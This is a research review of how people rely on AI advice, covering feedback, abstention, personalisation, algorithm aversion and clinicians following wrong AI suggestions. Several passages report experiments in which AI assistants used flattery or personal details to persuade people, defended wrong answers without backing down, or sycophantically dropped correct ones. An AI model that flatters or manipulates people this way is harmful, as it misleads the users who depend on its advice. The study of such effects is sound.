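Participants in these experiments either saw the correct answer immediately or got no feedback. A recruiter who uses an AI's recommendations may wait months to find out whether a recommended candidate does well, and she never learns how the rejected candidates would have done. Even a clear outcome can mislead her, since a good hire may leave because of a bad manager. If she follows the recommendations for a year without complaint, that is only weak evidence that she has judged their quality well.

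People who get no feedback on a model's accuracy often judge it by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked 301 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer. People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20 cases, though they were not always right. Depending on the group, the model matched the majority view on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. In every group it was right on exactly 70% of them, and nobody learned which predictions were correct.

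The groups then saw ten harder cases, on which all three models made identical predictions. People whose model had agreed with them more often now followed it more, whether it was right or wrong. They also thought it was more accurate, competent and reliable, although the models had performed equally well.

People can sensibly judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them if their confident opinions are usually correct. But in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, which used questions chosen to be difficult, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A recruiter who wrongly believes that only graduates make good salespeople will be impressed by a list of only graduates and suspicious of one that includes other candidates, which could help her see her mistake.

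We should also read the finding that people without feedback ignored the assistant's record in light of the agreement heuristic, because Jones and colleagues deliberately made agreement useless as a clue to accuracy. Every assistant agreed with the participant on two of the first four questions, and participants were wrong about two of them. Outside the laboratory, an assistant that was always wrong would soon contradict something its user knew. Earlier studies of human advisers, which Jones and colleagues cite, found that people could sometimes judge an adviser's quality without feedback. So the experiments probably overstate how long a very inaccurate assistant would go unnoticed, but they give good reason to worry about one that makes its errors on the subjects its users know least about.

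In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had got either 50% or 80% of them right. From then on, participants' reliance depended mostly on that figure and no longer on how often the model had agreed with them. An organisation that can't give staff prompt feedback on each decision could therefore test its system on past cases and tell staff how accurate it was.

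### Answers that sound unsure, and no answer at all

Lu and Yin cite earlier evidence that how much people rely on a model also depends on the confidence it attaches to each recommendation. *Personalized to Persuade* reports that when Kim and colleagues tested a search engine based on a language model, first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", lowered both trust in the system and agreement with its answers. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, describe the same work as evidence that such wording can reduce over-reliance.

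Agreeing less often with an AI helps people only if the answers it sounds unsure about are more likely to be wrong than the rest. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and expresses uncertainty about 25, which people then reject. If the uncertainty is spread at random, they reject about 20 right answers and five wrong ones. If it covers 15 of the 20 wrong answers, they reject those 15 and only ten right ones. People respond to the wording in the same way in both cases, so the difference in benefit comes from how well the AI's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

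Some systems go further and decline to answer. Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether this affects how people treat the answers the system does give. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

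In one group, the AI gave advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. These participants saw only the message "No advice available" twice between the third and sixth decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, which the researchers used to measure acceptance.

The effect of the AI sometimes declining to answer depended on how people rated their own financial skills. Among the 115 who rated themselves highest, acceptance was 53.3% if the AI had sometimes declined and 38.2% if it had not. Among the other 340, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4% respectively, which was not a significant difference. The effects in the two groups differed significantly from each other, but roughly cancelled out across the whole sample. An AI that declines some questions can therefore change how often people accept its other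 answers, but not in the same direction for everyone.

Among self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance of the AI's advice. When the experts' own first choice was poor, those in the group with abstentions and those in the group that always received advice had similar acceptance rates before the AI first declined to answer (61% and 57%). Afterwards, acceptance was 67% in the group with abstentions and 41% in the other group.

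Lower mental effort can explain only a small part of why experts accepted more advice from an AI that sometimes stayed silent. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to effort because experts found the task less demanding with this AI, but they estimate that lower effort accounted for only 2.3 of the about 15 percentage points. Experts also did not seem to infer that a selective adviser must be a better one, since abstention did not significantly raise their confidence in its recommendations.

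Such an inference would have been wrong anyway, because the researchers chose the silences at random. Ideally, a real system would decline the questions it was likely to get wrong, so its remaining answers would be more accurate and people would have more reason to accept them. The experiment couldn't test whether abstention also makes people accept more bad advice, because all the advice was good.

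### Warmth, flattery and personal details

An AI's manner is usually unrelated to its accuracy, but it could still affect what people accept. In an experiment in *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 people in the United Kingdom considered a fictional city's plan for flood barriers. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. After participants approved or rejected this budget, an AI assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same arguments with everyone, but with some people it added praise and emojis, and with some it explained the arguments through their work or hobbies.

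None of this detectably changed decisions. In every version, 54% to 60% of those who had approved the budget later rejected it. The additions did affect how much confidence people kept in the experts. Warmth alone and personal references alone each made the assistant about seven points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, but with both, it was about as persuasive as the plain version.

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American investors to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. When the AI linked its arguments to facts such as the investor's age, income and job, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. The changes tended to bring their rankings closer to the AI's. Matching the AI's style to the investor's personality made no reliable difference.

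The personal details made the AI's case more convincing without making its recommendation more suitable. Age and income do matter when choosing investments, but the researchers had assigned the AI's ranking in advance, without regard to who the investor was. The AI could use the same facts about someone's life to argue for any of the six possible rankings. These investors did not necessarily make worse choices, because the researchers had picked stocks for which any ranking was defensible.

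The two experiments may have had different results because the personal details served different purposes. An analogy from someone's hobby gives them no new reason to doubt a flood budget, whereas a remark about their income sounds like a reason to prefer one stock. The second kind of personalisation is already in use. Rahman and colleagues note that in June 2026 ChatGPT began letting people connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories" for more personal answers.

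People's ratings of the AI would not have revealed its influence on them. Investors who received personalised arguments said they felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as detectably more correct, trustworthy or intelligent.

The evidence on flattery is weaker because these experiments did not randomize it. Jones and colleagues classified the tactics used in 3,563 conversations. Flattery was the only tactic in the AI's opening message that predicted whether the AI would persuade someone who disagreed. The odds of success were about 2.5 times as high when the AI used it. The AI may have been more likely to flatter people who already seemed open to its view, although the researchers tried to account for how each person had begun the conversation. Flattery is not essential, since GPT-5 was highly persuasive while using it in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older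 GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

The assistants gave up their position in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended a right one. Backing down was therefore a sign that the answer was wrong. People responded sensibly and rarely switched to an answer the AI had just given up. But the newer model never backed down in 702 conversations, so people who talked to it had no such sign. Backing down may also mislead people who use ordinary chatbots, because a chatbot that tends to agree with its users can abandon a correct answer when someone objects.

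### What people need to see

People respond best to confirmed results, either the correct answer after each decision or an overall accuracy figure. They are much worse at judging an AI's reliability from conversation alone, particularly on subjects they know little about. The AI's agreement with their own view is a useful signal only if their judgement is sound, and its expressed doubt is useful only when it matches its actual chance of error. Personal details can change people's decisions even when they have no bearing on whether the advice is correct.

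To judge an AI's reliability, people therefore need to check its answers against something other than their own opinion or the AI's account of itself. They also need to check many cases. The assistants that were always right or always wrong were easy to tell apart after four questions, but real systems differ by much less. An AI that is right 95% of the time makes one mistake in 20 cases on average, but one that is right 85% of the time still has about an 18% chance of making no more than one. A careful user could easily mistake the worse system for the better one, so an organisation with records of hundreds of cases should share the results instead of leaving each person to learn from experience.

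Those results should come from cases like the ones people actually face, and should show how often the AI is right when it and its users disagree. A recruiter would then know how much weight to give the list in general, but she would still have to look at the candidates to find the unsuitable ones on it.

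## How the task, the person and control over the decision change acceptance

People are more willing to follow an AI when they think it is better than humans at the task, when they doubt their own ability and when they make the final decision. Some of these conditions affect how likely the advice is to be right, but none of them shows which of the AI's answers are right.

### Which tasks people leave to an AI

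In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), Qin and colleagues pooled 442 results from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants in total, that compared how people respond to AI and to humans. They proposed that people prefer AI only if it seems more capable than humans at the task and the task doesn't seem to call for personal treatment. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives detecting fraud and sorting large datasets as examples of such tasks. People resist AI more in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis, where they want someone to recognise their particular circumstances.

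The results supported the proposal. Where both conditions held, people favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise they favoured humans by 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63). If responses follow bell curves, about 61% of responses to the AI were more favourable than the average response to a human in the first case, and about 69% were less favourable in the second.

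Results vary widely around these averages. In supplementary analyses, Qin and colleagues removed eight outliers and estimated the range in which 80% of comparable results should fall. Even for tasks that met both conditions, that range ran from 0.67 in favour of AI to 0.14 in favour of humans. They also tested whether people accept machines for analytical tasks and reject them for emotional ones, but this distinction did not predict where people would prefer AI.

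The preference for AI was stronger in studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behaviour. It was also stronger for physical robots than for algorithms, in countries with low unemployment, and when each participant judged only an AI or only a human. The preference for humans was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use.

In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) pooled 287 results from about 119,000 people and found a small overall reluctance to accept AI, of 0.15 standard deviations. This reluctance was smaller in more recent publications, by about 0.02 standard deviations a year. The trend is a poor basis for a forecast because it compares studies of different systems and tasks.

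Li and colleagues found no significant difference between attitudes and behaviour in a direct comparison, but after they adjusted for other features of the studies, acceptance was 0.27 lower for behaviour. Both meta-analyses therefore give some reason to think that, when a human is the alternative, people express more favourable views of AI than their behaviour reflects. The experiments on biased hiring found a gap in the other direction, but the people screening CVs in those experiments had no human adviser.

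People were more accepting of AI in studies that presented it as more capable than humans (by 0.48), though only 21 of the 287 results involved an AI that people saw as more capable. They were less accepting when the task involved moral judgement (by 0.20) or sensitive personal data (by 0.23). They also preferred general-purpose systems to specialist ones, which is evidence against the idea that people defer to an AI because it is labelled a specialist. The reliability of the AI's results made no detectable difference, but this may not be true of individual decisions, because Li and colleagues were comparing whole studies that differed in many other ways.

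Someone who prefers AI for the tasks they think it does better has roughly calibrated trust, if they are right about its ability. They still have to decide what to do with each answer.

### When the task gets harder

People have good reason to seek help with a difficult task, but that help is also harder to check. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran three experiments in which 1,500 participants estimated the number of people in photographs of crowds. After making a first estimate, participants saw advice and could revise their answer. The researchers attributed the advice either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 people, but used the same numbers for both.

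In the first experiment, the advice was always the true count. On easy photographs, people gave it about 0.11 more weight (on the scale from 0 to 1) when they thought it came from an algorithm. On hard photographs, they gave more weight to both kinds of advice, and the extra weight given to the algorithm's advice grew by about 0.04. In the second experiment, where each person received both kinds, the stated source made no significant difference on easy photographs, but that extra weight was again about 0.04 larger on hard ones.

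In the third experiment, half of the advice was bad, giving double the true count. People gave good advice more weight than bad advice, by 0.11 when it came from the crowd and about 0.15 when it came from the algorithm. Bogert and colleagues conclude that people penalise an algorithm more for bad advice. But people also gave the algorithm's good advice more weight than the crowd's, and the estimates imply that they still gave bad advice slightly more weight when it was labelled as the algorithm's.

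The difference between how people responded to good and bad advice also depended on how hard the photograph was. If the researchers coded the quality of advice the same way throughout their analysis, the difference disappeared on hard photographs. This is plausible, because it is easy to tell 20 people from 40 in a picture but hard to tell 400 from 800. People would then have relied on advice most where they were least able to judge it, which is sensible only if the adviser stays accurate on hard cases.

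### How people treat the same advice from an algorithm and a person

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, also gave people identical advice under different labels. In their first experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164) and guessed again. On average, they moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the estimate if they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30% if they thought it came from other people.

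The difference persisted when people made more subjective predictions about how songs would rank in the Billboard chart and whether one stranger would find another attractive.

| Task | Participants | Weight on human advice | Weight on algorithm's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecasting song rankings | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
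| Guessing a person's weight (repeat) | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Visual estimate, with the advice's origin explained | 671 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, many of them from a society for the study of judgement and decision making, to predict the results on romantic attraction. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give human advice 0.14 more weight than advice from an algorithm, but people gave it about 0.11 less.

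People who prefer an algorithm's advice can still use too little of it. In the last experiment in the table, the researchers told participants that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people. A participant who wants to be accurate should give one person's guess about as much weight as her own, but should replace her own guess with the average of 314. Participants gave the person's advice about 0.26 less weight than they should have, and the algorithm's 0.66 less.

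The preference for algorithms also weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Logg and colleagues told 403 people they would estimate how US states ranked by number of airline passengers and earn a bonus for accuracy. Before seeing any data, participants chose which estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Participants were equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but more confident in themselves than in another participant.

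This result helps to explain why studies of aversion and appreciation seem to conflict. Some reluctance to use an algorithm is attachment to one's own opinion, which would also make people reluctant to take a human's advice. The participants also hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the best-known experiments on aversion, people were also willing to use an algorithm before they saw it make mistakes.

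These experiments show how a label changes acceptance, but they reveal little about whether people accept good advice more readily than bad. The advice was usually accurate, so people who gave it more weight did better whether or not they had thought about its quality.

### Experts, and people who think they are

Logg and colleagues also compared 301 members of the public with 70 people who worked in US national security, most of them government employees or contractors. Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and estimated the probability of three events. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals heavily discounted both.

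The professionals and the members of the public forecast about equally well when the advice came from people, but the members of the public did better when it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals lost accuracy by ignoring the algorithm's advice.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it seems because it rests on only three events. The advice gave a 20% chance that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, but Tesla did not. It gave a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of that year, and one did on 29 December. It gave a 54% chance that Britain would formally start to leave the European Union before July 2017, which happened.

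The researchers scored forecasts with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one:

Brier score = (probability given to the event − outcome)² + (probability given to its not happening − opposite outcome)²

The outcome is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and the opposite outcome is coded the other way round. The advice scored 0.08, 1.55 and 0.42 on the three events, an average of 0.68. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.50. The advice came from a well-run forecasting tournament, so it was reasonable to expect it to be good, and the experts may have done even worse by trusting themselves. But three events, one of which the advice got badly wrong, are too few to establish how much accuracy people usually lose by ignoring an algorithm. There is stronger evidence that this group of experts gave advice little weight.

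An expert who knows more than an adviser should discount its advice, but people who mistakenly believe they know more may also do so. In *Knowing About Knowing*, 249 people answered six difficult multiple-choice questions about logical reasoning. For each question, they gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI answered four of the six correctly. Afterwards, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

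| How people judged their own score | Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | Final answers right | Adopted the AI's answer when only it was right | Kept their own answer when only they were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 32% | 45% | 27% | 27% |
| Accurately | 53% | 61% | 58% | 41% |
| Too low | 50% | 72% | 65% | 67% |

People who overrated themselves switched to the AI's answer less often. The researchers had predicted this and attribute it to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at a task also lack the skill to notice it. These participants were also the most likely to give up a correct answer when the AI was wrong, so they were not just stubborn but also poor at judging when to resist the AI.

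It is also unclear whether overconfidence caused their mistakes. The researchers measured overconfidence by subtracting each person's actual score from their estimate, and they based the actual score on final answers, given after seeing the AI's advice. Someone who rejected good advice therefore got a lower score and was more likely to count as overconfident.

The results of a tutorial that showed people their mistakes do not settle the question. Among people who had overrated themselves, accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, which was not a significant change. Among those who had underrated themselves, it fell from 73% to 55%. The researchers suggest that the tutorial gave the second group an illusion of being better than the AI. But some of the change in both groups could have happened without the tutorial, because the grouping had partly sorted people by their scores, and people who score unusually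 high or low on one short test tend to score closer to the average on the next.

### Who has the last word

Chugunova and Sele hypothesize, based on a comparison of experiments, that people welcome an AI's advice but resist letting it decide. Most studies that found aversion asked people to choose between a human and a machine as the decision-maker. When the machine only advised, people were often happy to use it and sometimes relied on it too much.

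In one medical experiment in the review, people's resistance to a medical AI disappeared when the researchers described it as supporting a doctor instead of replacing one. In another, participants could leave a moral decision to a doctor, a computer, or a doctor advised by a computer, and they most often chose the advised doctor.

The later meta-analysis by Li and colleagues fits this account. Acceptance was 0.34 standard deviations lower for AI that acted by itself than for AI that gave advice. How much the user took part in the process made no detectable difference. People therefore seem to care more about who makes the final decision than about how much they take part in reaching it.

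There are exceptions to this reluctance. Chugunova and Sele describe a field experiment in which warehouse workers at the Chinese company Alibaba thought that lists of items to collect were assigned more fairly by an algorithm than by a manager. In a laboratory experiment, people who assembled Lego sets with a robot were more satisfied the more scheduling decisions it made. The warehouse workers, at least, had no authority to give up, because a manager would otherwise have assigned the lists. The reluctance may apply mainly to decisions that people see as their own or as belonging to someone they trust.

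People who have the final say may not use it well. They are comfortable when the machine advises and the human decides, but automation bias, which the review also covers, occurs in this same arrangement. For instance, professionals who read mammograms with detection software became more likely to miss cancers that the software had failed to mark. An employer could therefore satisfy its staff by leaving the final decision to them and still find that they approve the system's mistakes.

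### Whether a small power to adjust makes a difference

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would use an imperfect algorithm if they had some control over its output. In three studies, participants earned money for accurate forecasts and chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The preference held even when the researchers severely restricted the modifications.

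This restriction leaves little room for judgement. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a student will score in the 60th percentile on a test, and the person using it may change the forecast by at most two points. She is convinced the student will score in the 85th percentile, so she enters 62. She has disagreed as strongly as the rules allow, yet her weight on advice is 23/25, or 0.92. If the student then scores in the 80th percentile, her adjustment has reduced the error from 20 points to 18.

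Her decision to use the algorithm was conditional, because she might have refused it without the power to adjust its forecasts. But she now accepts each forecast almost unconditionally, since the rules keep her close to it whatever she thinks of the case. If she believes she is checking the forecasts, she is mostly mistaken. A token power to adjust changes whether people adopt a system much more than it changes what they accept from it.

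A tight limit on how far people can adjust an algorithm's forecasts can still help when the algorithm is more accurate than they are. It stops them from replacing good forecasts with bad ones, as many managers did when they overruled hiring tests. The limit does harm when the algorithm makes large errors that a person could have caught. It would also be unfair to hold someone responsible for an outcome that they could change by only two points.

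An organisation could find out whether people's adjustments reflect real judgement by recording their direction and comparing it with the forecast errors. If people tend to raise forecasts that turn out too low and lower those that turn out too high, they know something the algorithm doesn't, and allowing larger adjustments might improve the results. If the direction is unrelated to the errors, the power to adjust only makes the system more agreeable to use.

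Many decisions, such as whether to invite a candidate or order a biopsy, are yes or no and can't be adjusted slightly. The nearest equivalent would be a small quota of overrides. A recruiter with three overrides for a hundred candidates could completely correct three serious errors, which the forecaster could never do with an adjustment of two points. But the recruiter would need to know which decisions to override.

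### Right advice for the wrong reasons

Some decisions have no correct answer to compare advice with, and people may judge the advice by whether it fits their values. Park and colleagues investigated whether people care more about an adviser's conclusion or the adviser's reasons. One of their eight dilemmas was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a presentation for work.

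Suppose a participant's questionnaire showed that she valued caring for others above achievement. One AI adviser told her to go to the party because going would show that she cared. A second also told her to go, but to strengthen her reputation. A third told her to stay home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

Participants picked the adviser with the right conclusion and the wrong reasons 29% of the time, and the one that was right on both counts 31% of the time, which was not a significant difference. They picked the third adviser, which had the right reasons and the other conclusion, more often than either. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative that starts from what they care about. However, participants only chose whom to ask, and the researchers did not record what they would have decided, so the study does not show whether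 they would have taken the advice.

The preference for the third adviser faded when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks. Among those who still chose an adviser, support shifted by about 13 percentage points from the third adviser to the one that shared both their reasons and their conclusions, although neither was then clearly ahead. People can freely reject a surprising suggestion, but they may not want surprises from something that acts on their behalf. The change of task could also explain the shift, because participants had read the advisers' replies to the first dilemmas but had to guess how they would handle the new tasks.

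People refused all three advisers more often for acting on their behalf than for consulting. Refusals for drafting a message fell in between, at 27% of choices. The third of participants with the strongest preferences among their values refused consulting and drafting most often, in 17% and 41% of choices, compared with 5% and 16% in the third with the weakest preferences. Refusals for acting on a person's behalf were common in every group and had no significant relationship with how strong people's preferences were.

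Reasons that match a person's values are a weak safeguard. The researchers had language models write four replies to each dilemma, so that either value could support either choice. A chatbot with information about a person's values can therefore appeal to them to argue for either option. The person would have to check whether the reasons support the conclusion, which the experiment did not test.

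### Where the AI's answer appears

Acceptance can also depend on the layout of a page. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied the AI summaries of customer reviews that Amazon shows with its products. They asked 278 people in the United States to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants read the seller's description, then either an AI summary followed by four customer reviews or the reviews followed by the summary. After each step, they rated the product and their willingness to buy it on five-point scales.

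The researchers controlled whether the summary and the reviews were favourable. They took Amazon's real summaries and reversed the judgements where necessary, so that one version described a camera's autofocus as fast and another as slow. On average, a summary moved people's opinion of the product 0.64 points towards the summary's judgement. The table shows how this effect varied for someone with an average prior opinion, calculated from the researchers' statistical model.

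| When people saw the summary | Shift after a positive summary | Shift after a negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | 0.30 points | 1.48 points |
| After the reviews | 0.16 points | 0.62 points |

Reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. When the reviews and the summary disagreed, people moved about 0.7 points further towards the reviews than towards the summary.

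Wang and colleagues call this pattern "conditional reliance" because people followed the summaries much more in some conditions than in others. Acceptance was conditional, but the conditions they identified were the summary's position and whether it was negative. They did not test whether people followed accurate summaries more than inaccurate ones, and participants had no way to find out whether the autofocus was fast. A group could therefore show strong conditional reliance in this sense without any selectivity.

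Some of the pattern may still be sensible. Someone who has just read the reviews has less to learn from a summary, while someone who has read a summary can still learn details from the reviews. Negative summaries may have had more effect partly because people had already read a seller's flattering description, so their ratings had less room to rise. Siding with the reviews when they conflicted with the summary is harder to justify, because participants saw only four reviews, chosen to be all positive or all negative, while a real summary draws on many more customers.

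People did not always notice what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the AI summary had changed their rating more. The reverse happened in only about 5% of cases. A review can be helpful without influencing someone, by confirming what they already think. But a shopper who says she trusts customers over AI may have formed her opinion from the summary at the top of the page before reading any reviews.

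## What people do with AI advice at work

Professionals usually have more information than participants in an experiment. A doctor can examine the patient again, and a social worker can look up a family's records. But they also have less time and more at stake, and they may never find out whether the AI was right. Research suggests that few professionals accept everything an AI recommends. Many still abandon correct decisions when the AI gives wrong advice, and some of the reasons people follow advice have little to do with its quality.

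### How to study acceptance outside the laboratory

The simplest source of evidence is an override log, which records each recommendation and what the person decided. A hospital could use one to find out how often its doctors depart from an AI's advice, and whether they do so more at night or with certain kinds of patients. But the log doesn't record what a doctor would have decided alone, so it can't show whether a doctor who followed the advice was influenced by it or already agreed with it. It also doesn't show which overrides were right.

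Approval records for AI agents have the same weakness. An agent carries out tasks itself and may ask for permission before it deletes a file or sends an email. If a programmer approves 98 of an agent's 100 requests, the two refused may have been the only harmful ones, or they may have been harmless. Someone has to review the requests to find out.

An audit of whether people check AI advice records what they did before deciding, such as which files they opened and for how long. This is better evidence than a survey, which can only count the people who say they check. But an audit can't show how well someone checked, because a radiologist can look straight at a tumour and miss it. Audits are most informative when they find no checking at all, since a person who never opened the file can't have based their acceptance of the recommendation on the file's contents.

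An organisation can also choose at random which staff, or which cases, receive the AI's advice. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference between their decisions must come from the advice. But this comparison covers only the advice the system actually gives. Researchers can't responsibly give deliberately wrong advice about the care of real patients, so they mostly study errors using past or invented cases.

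Occasionally a technical fault shows wrong output to people making real decisions, which researchers can't do deliberately. They can then compare how people treated the wrong output and the correct output. But nobody assigned the fault at random, so the cases it affected may differ from the rest, which weakens the comparison.

All these methods are harder to use when nobody learns the right answer. A doctor can give a patient only one course of treatment, and may never know whether another would have worked better. Researchers can substitute expert opinion, later events or the output that a properly working system would have given, but each of these can be wrong. Without any such standard, they can still find out whether acceptance varies and what it varies with, but not whether people accept the right advice.

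### Doctors who negotiate with an AI

The best treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is often unclear. Doctors give fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about when to use each and how much to give. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while choosing treatments for four patients from past hospital records. The clinicians made decisions for the first patient without AI, then saw recommendations for the other three from an AI trained on the records of 18,143 patients.

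The researchers chose moments when the AI's recommendation differed from what clinicians had most often done. Participants chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time, only slightly more than the 33% who chose it without seeing any recommendation. By the calculation for experiments without initial answers, the AI changed about 13% of the decisions it could have changed (9 of a possible 67 percentage points). With so few decisions, even this may be due to chance.

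Clinicians varied widely around this average. Seven ignored the AI in every decision, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. Three either adopted a recommendation completely or dismissed it, and they mostly adopted it when they were unsure. The remaining 12 "negotiated", in Sivaraman and colleagues' term, often taking one part of a recommendation and rejecting, adjusting or postponing the rest. One agreed with the AI about which treatment to give and was then glad to let it set the dose. Another didn't object to the recommended vasopressor, but wanted to try fluids first and wait a couple of hours.

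An override log would have counted the clinician who postponed the drug as rejecting the advice, although she might have given the drug by the end of the shift. It would also have overstated the AI's influence in other decisions. About 30 of the 72 decisions made with the AI matched its recommendation, but the researchers found only 12 in which a clinician had fully changed a plan to fit it.

Some of the clinicians' reasons for refusing were good. Eleven said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or the patient's response to having their legs raised, which the AI did not have. Other reasons were more doubtful. Eight clinicians expected the AI's advice to match the standard guidelines, and five, mostly experienced ones, judged it against their own habits. An AI that could improve on current practice would sometimes have to depart from it, and these clinicians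 would then trust it less.

Clinicians rated the AI as more useful when a chart showed which measurements had shaped its assessment of the patient, and they said it gave them more confidence, but they did not follow its advice more often. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so growing familiarity could explain some of the change in ratings.

The clinicians' acceptance was conditional, but it is impossible to say whether it was selective. Nobody knows which treatments would have been best, and no one had yet tested in live patients whether following this AI saves lives.

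### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Diagnosis is easier to study because researchers can often establish the right answer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 40 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

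Doctors may be vulnerable to wrong advice from people as well as from machines. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors significantly less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI advice and 50% of the time with inaccurate AI advice. With the inaccurate advice, they more often treated patients who didn't need treatment and more often failed to treat patients who did. Accuracy fell more among advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, than among physicians.

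These results describe only what happens when AI is wrong, so they don't show whether doctors would be better off without it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) also covers cases where the AI was right. With help from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted the LLM's correct answer 64.3% of the time when their own had been wrong, but gave up their own correct answer about 35% of the time when the LLM was wrong.

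Those two rates, 64% and 35%, differ by about 29 percentage points. That is twice the selectivity Berger and colleagues found in their pooled experiments, but the comparison is loose because the physicians' figures exclude cases in which the physician and the LLM gave different wrong answers. The estimate for resisting wrong advice is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 78%.

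Whether the LLM backed its answer with a citation made a great difference:

| The LLM's answer | Right advice adopted | Right answer given up when the LLM was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 64% | 35% | 29 points |
| Without a supporting citation | 34% | 8% | 26 points |
| With a supporting citation | 77% | 65% | 12 points |

Physicians accepted both correct and wrong advice more often when it came with a citation, but the increase was larger for wrong advice. Their d′, a signal detection measure of how well they told good advice from bad, fell from about 1.0 to 0.4. The researchers sorted the answers by whether they had a citation, so the two sets may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern makes sense because a citation may be a fair sign that an answer is reliable on average, but only someone who reads the source can tell whether it supports this answer about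 this patient.

### How much harm rare errors do

Many trials plant far more errors than doctors would meet in practice. For example, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) put serious mistakes into ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for three of six cases. A trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) had an error rate closer to what a hospital might accept. Pathologists examined lung samples with and without an AI, and its prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%.

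In 93 of those 120 readings (78%), the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's mistake. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Only 12 diagnoses went from right to wrong, which is 0.2% of all assisted readings. Someone who saw only a log of the final decisions would see what looked like severe automation bias, because the log would leave out the diagnoses made without the AI.

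The pathologists were not necessarily good at resisting the AI's errors. Without help, they had been wrong in at least 81 of the 120 cases, so they had been right in at most 39. They therefore seem to have given up a correct diagnosis in at least 12 of 39 cases, or 31%, which is close to the 35% among the physicians who used an LLM. A few of these changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. The AI did little damage mainly because it was rarely wrong, and because the pathologists had usually misdiagnosed the same cases without it.

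An AI like this is probably worth following, but doing so is safe only while it stays accurate. If an update or a new type of scanner made it wrong in 20% of cases, many of the new errors might be on samples that pathologists could have diagnosed easily. We can't assume that the pathologists would catch most of these errors.

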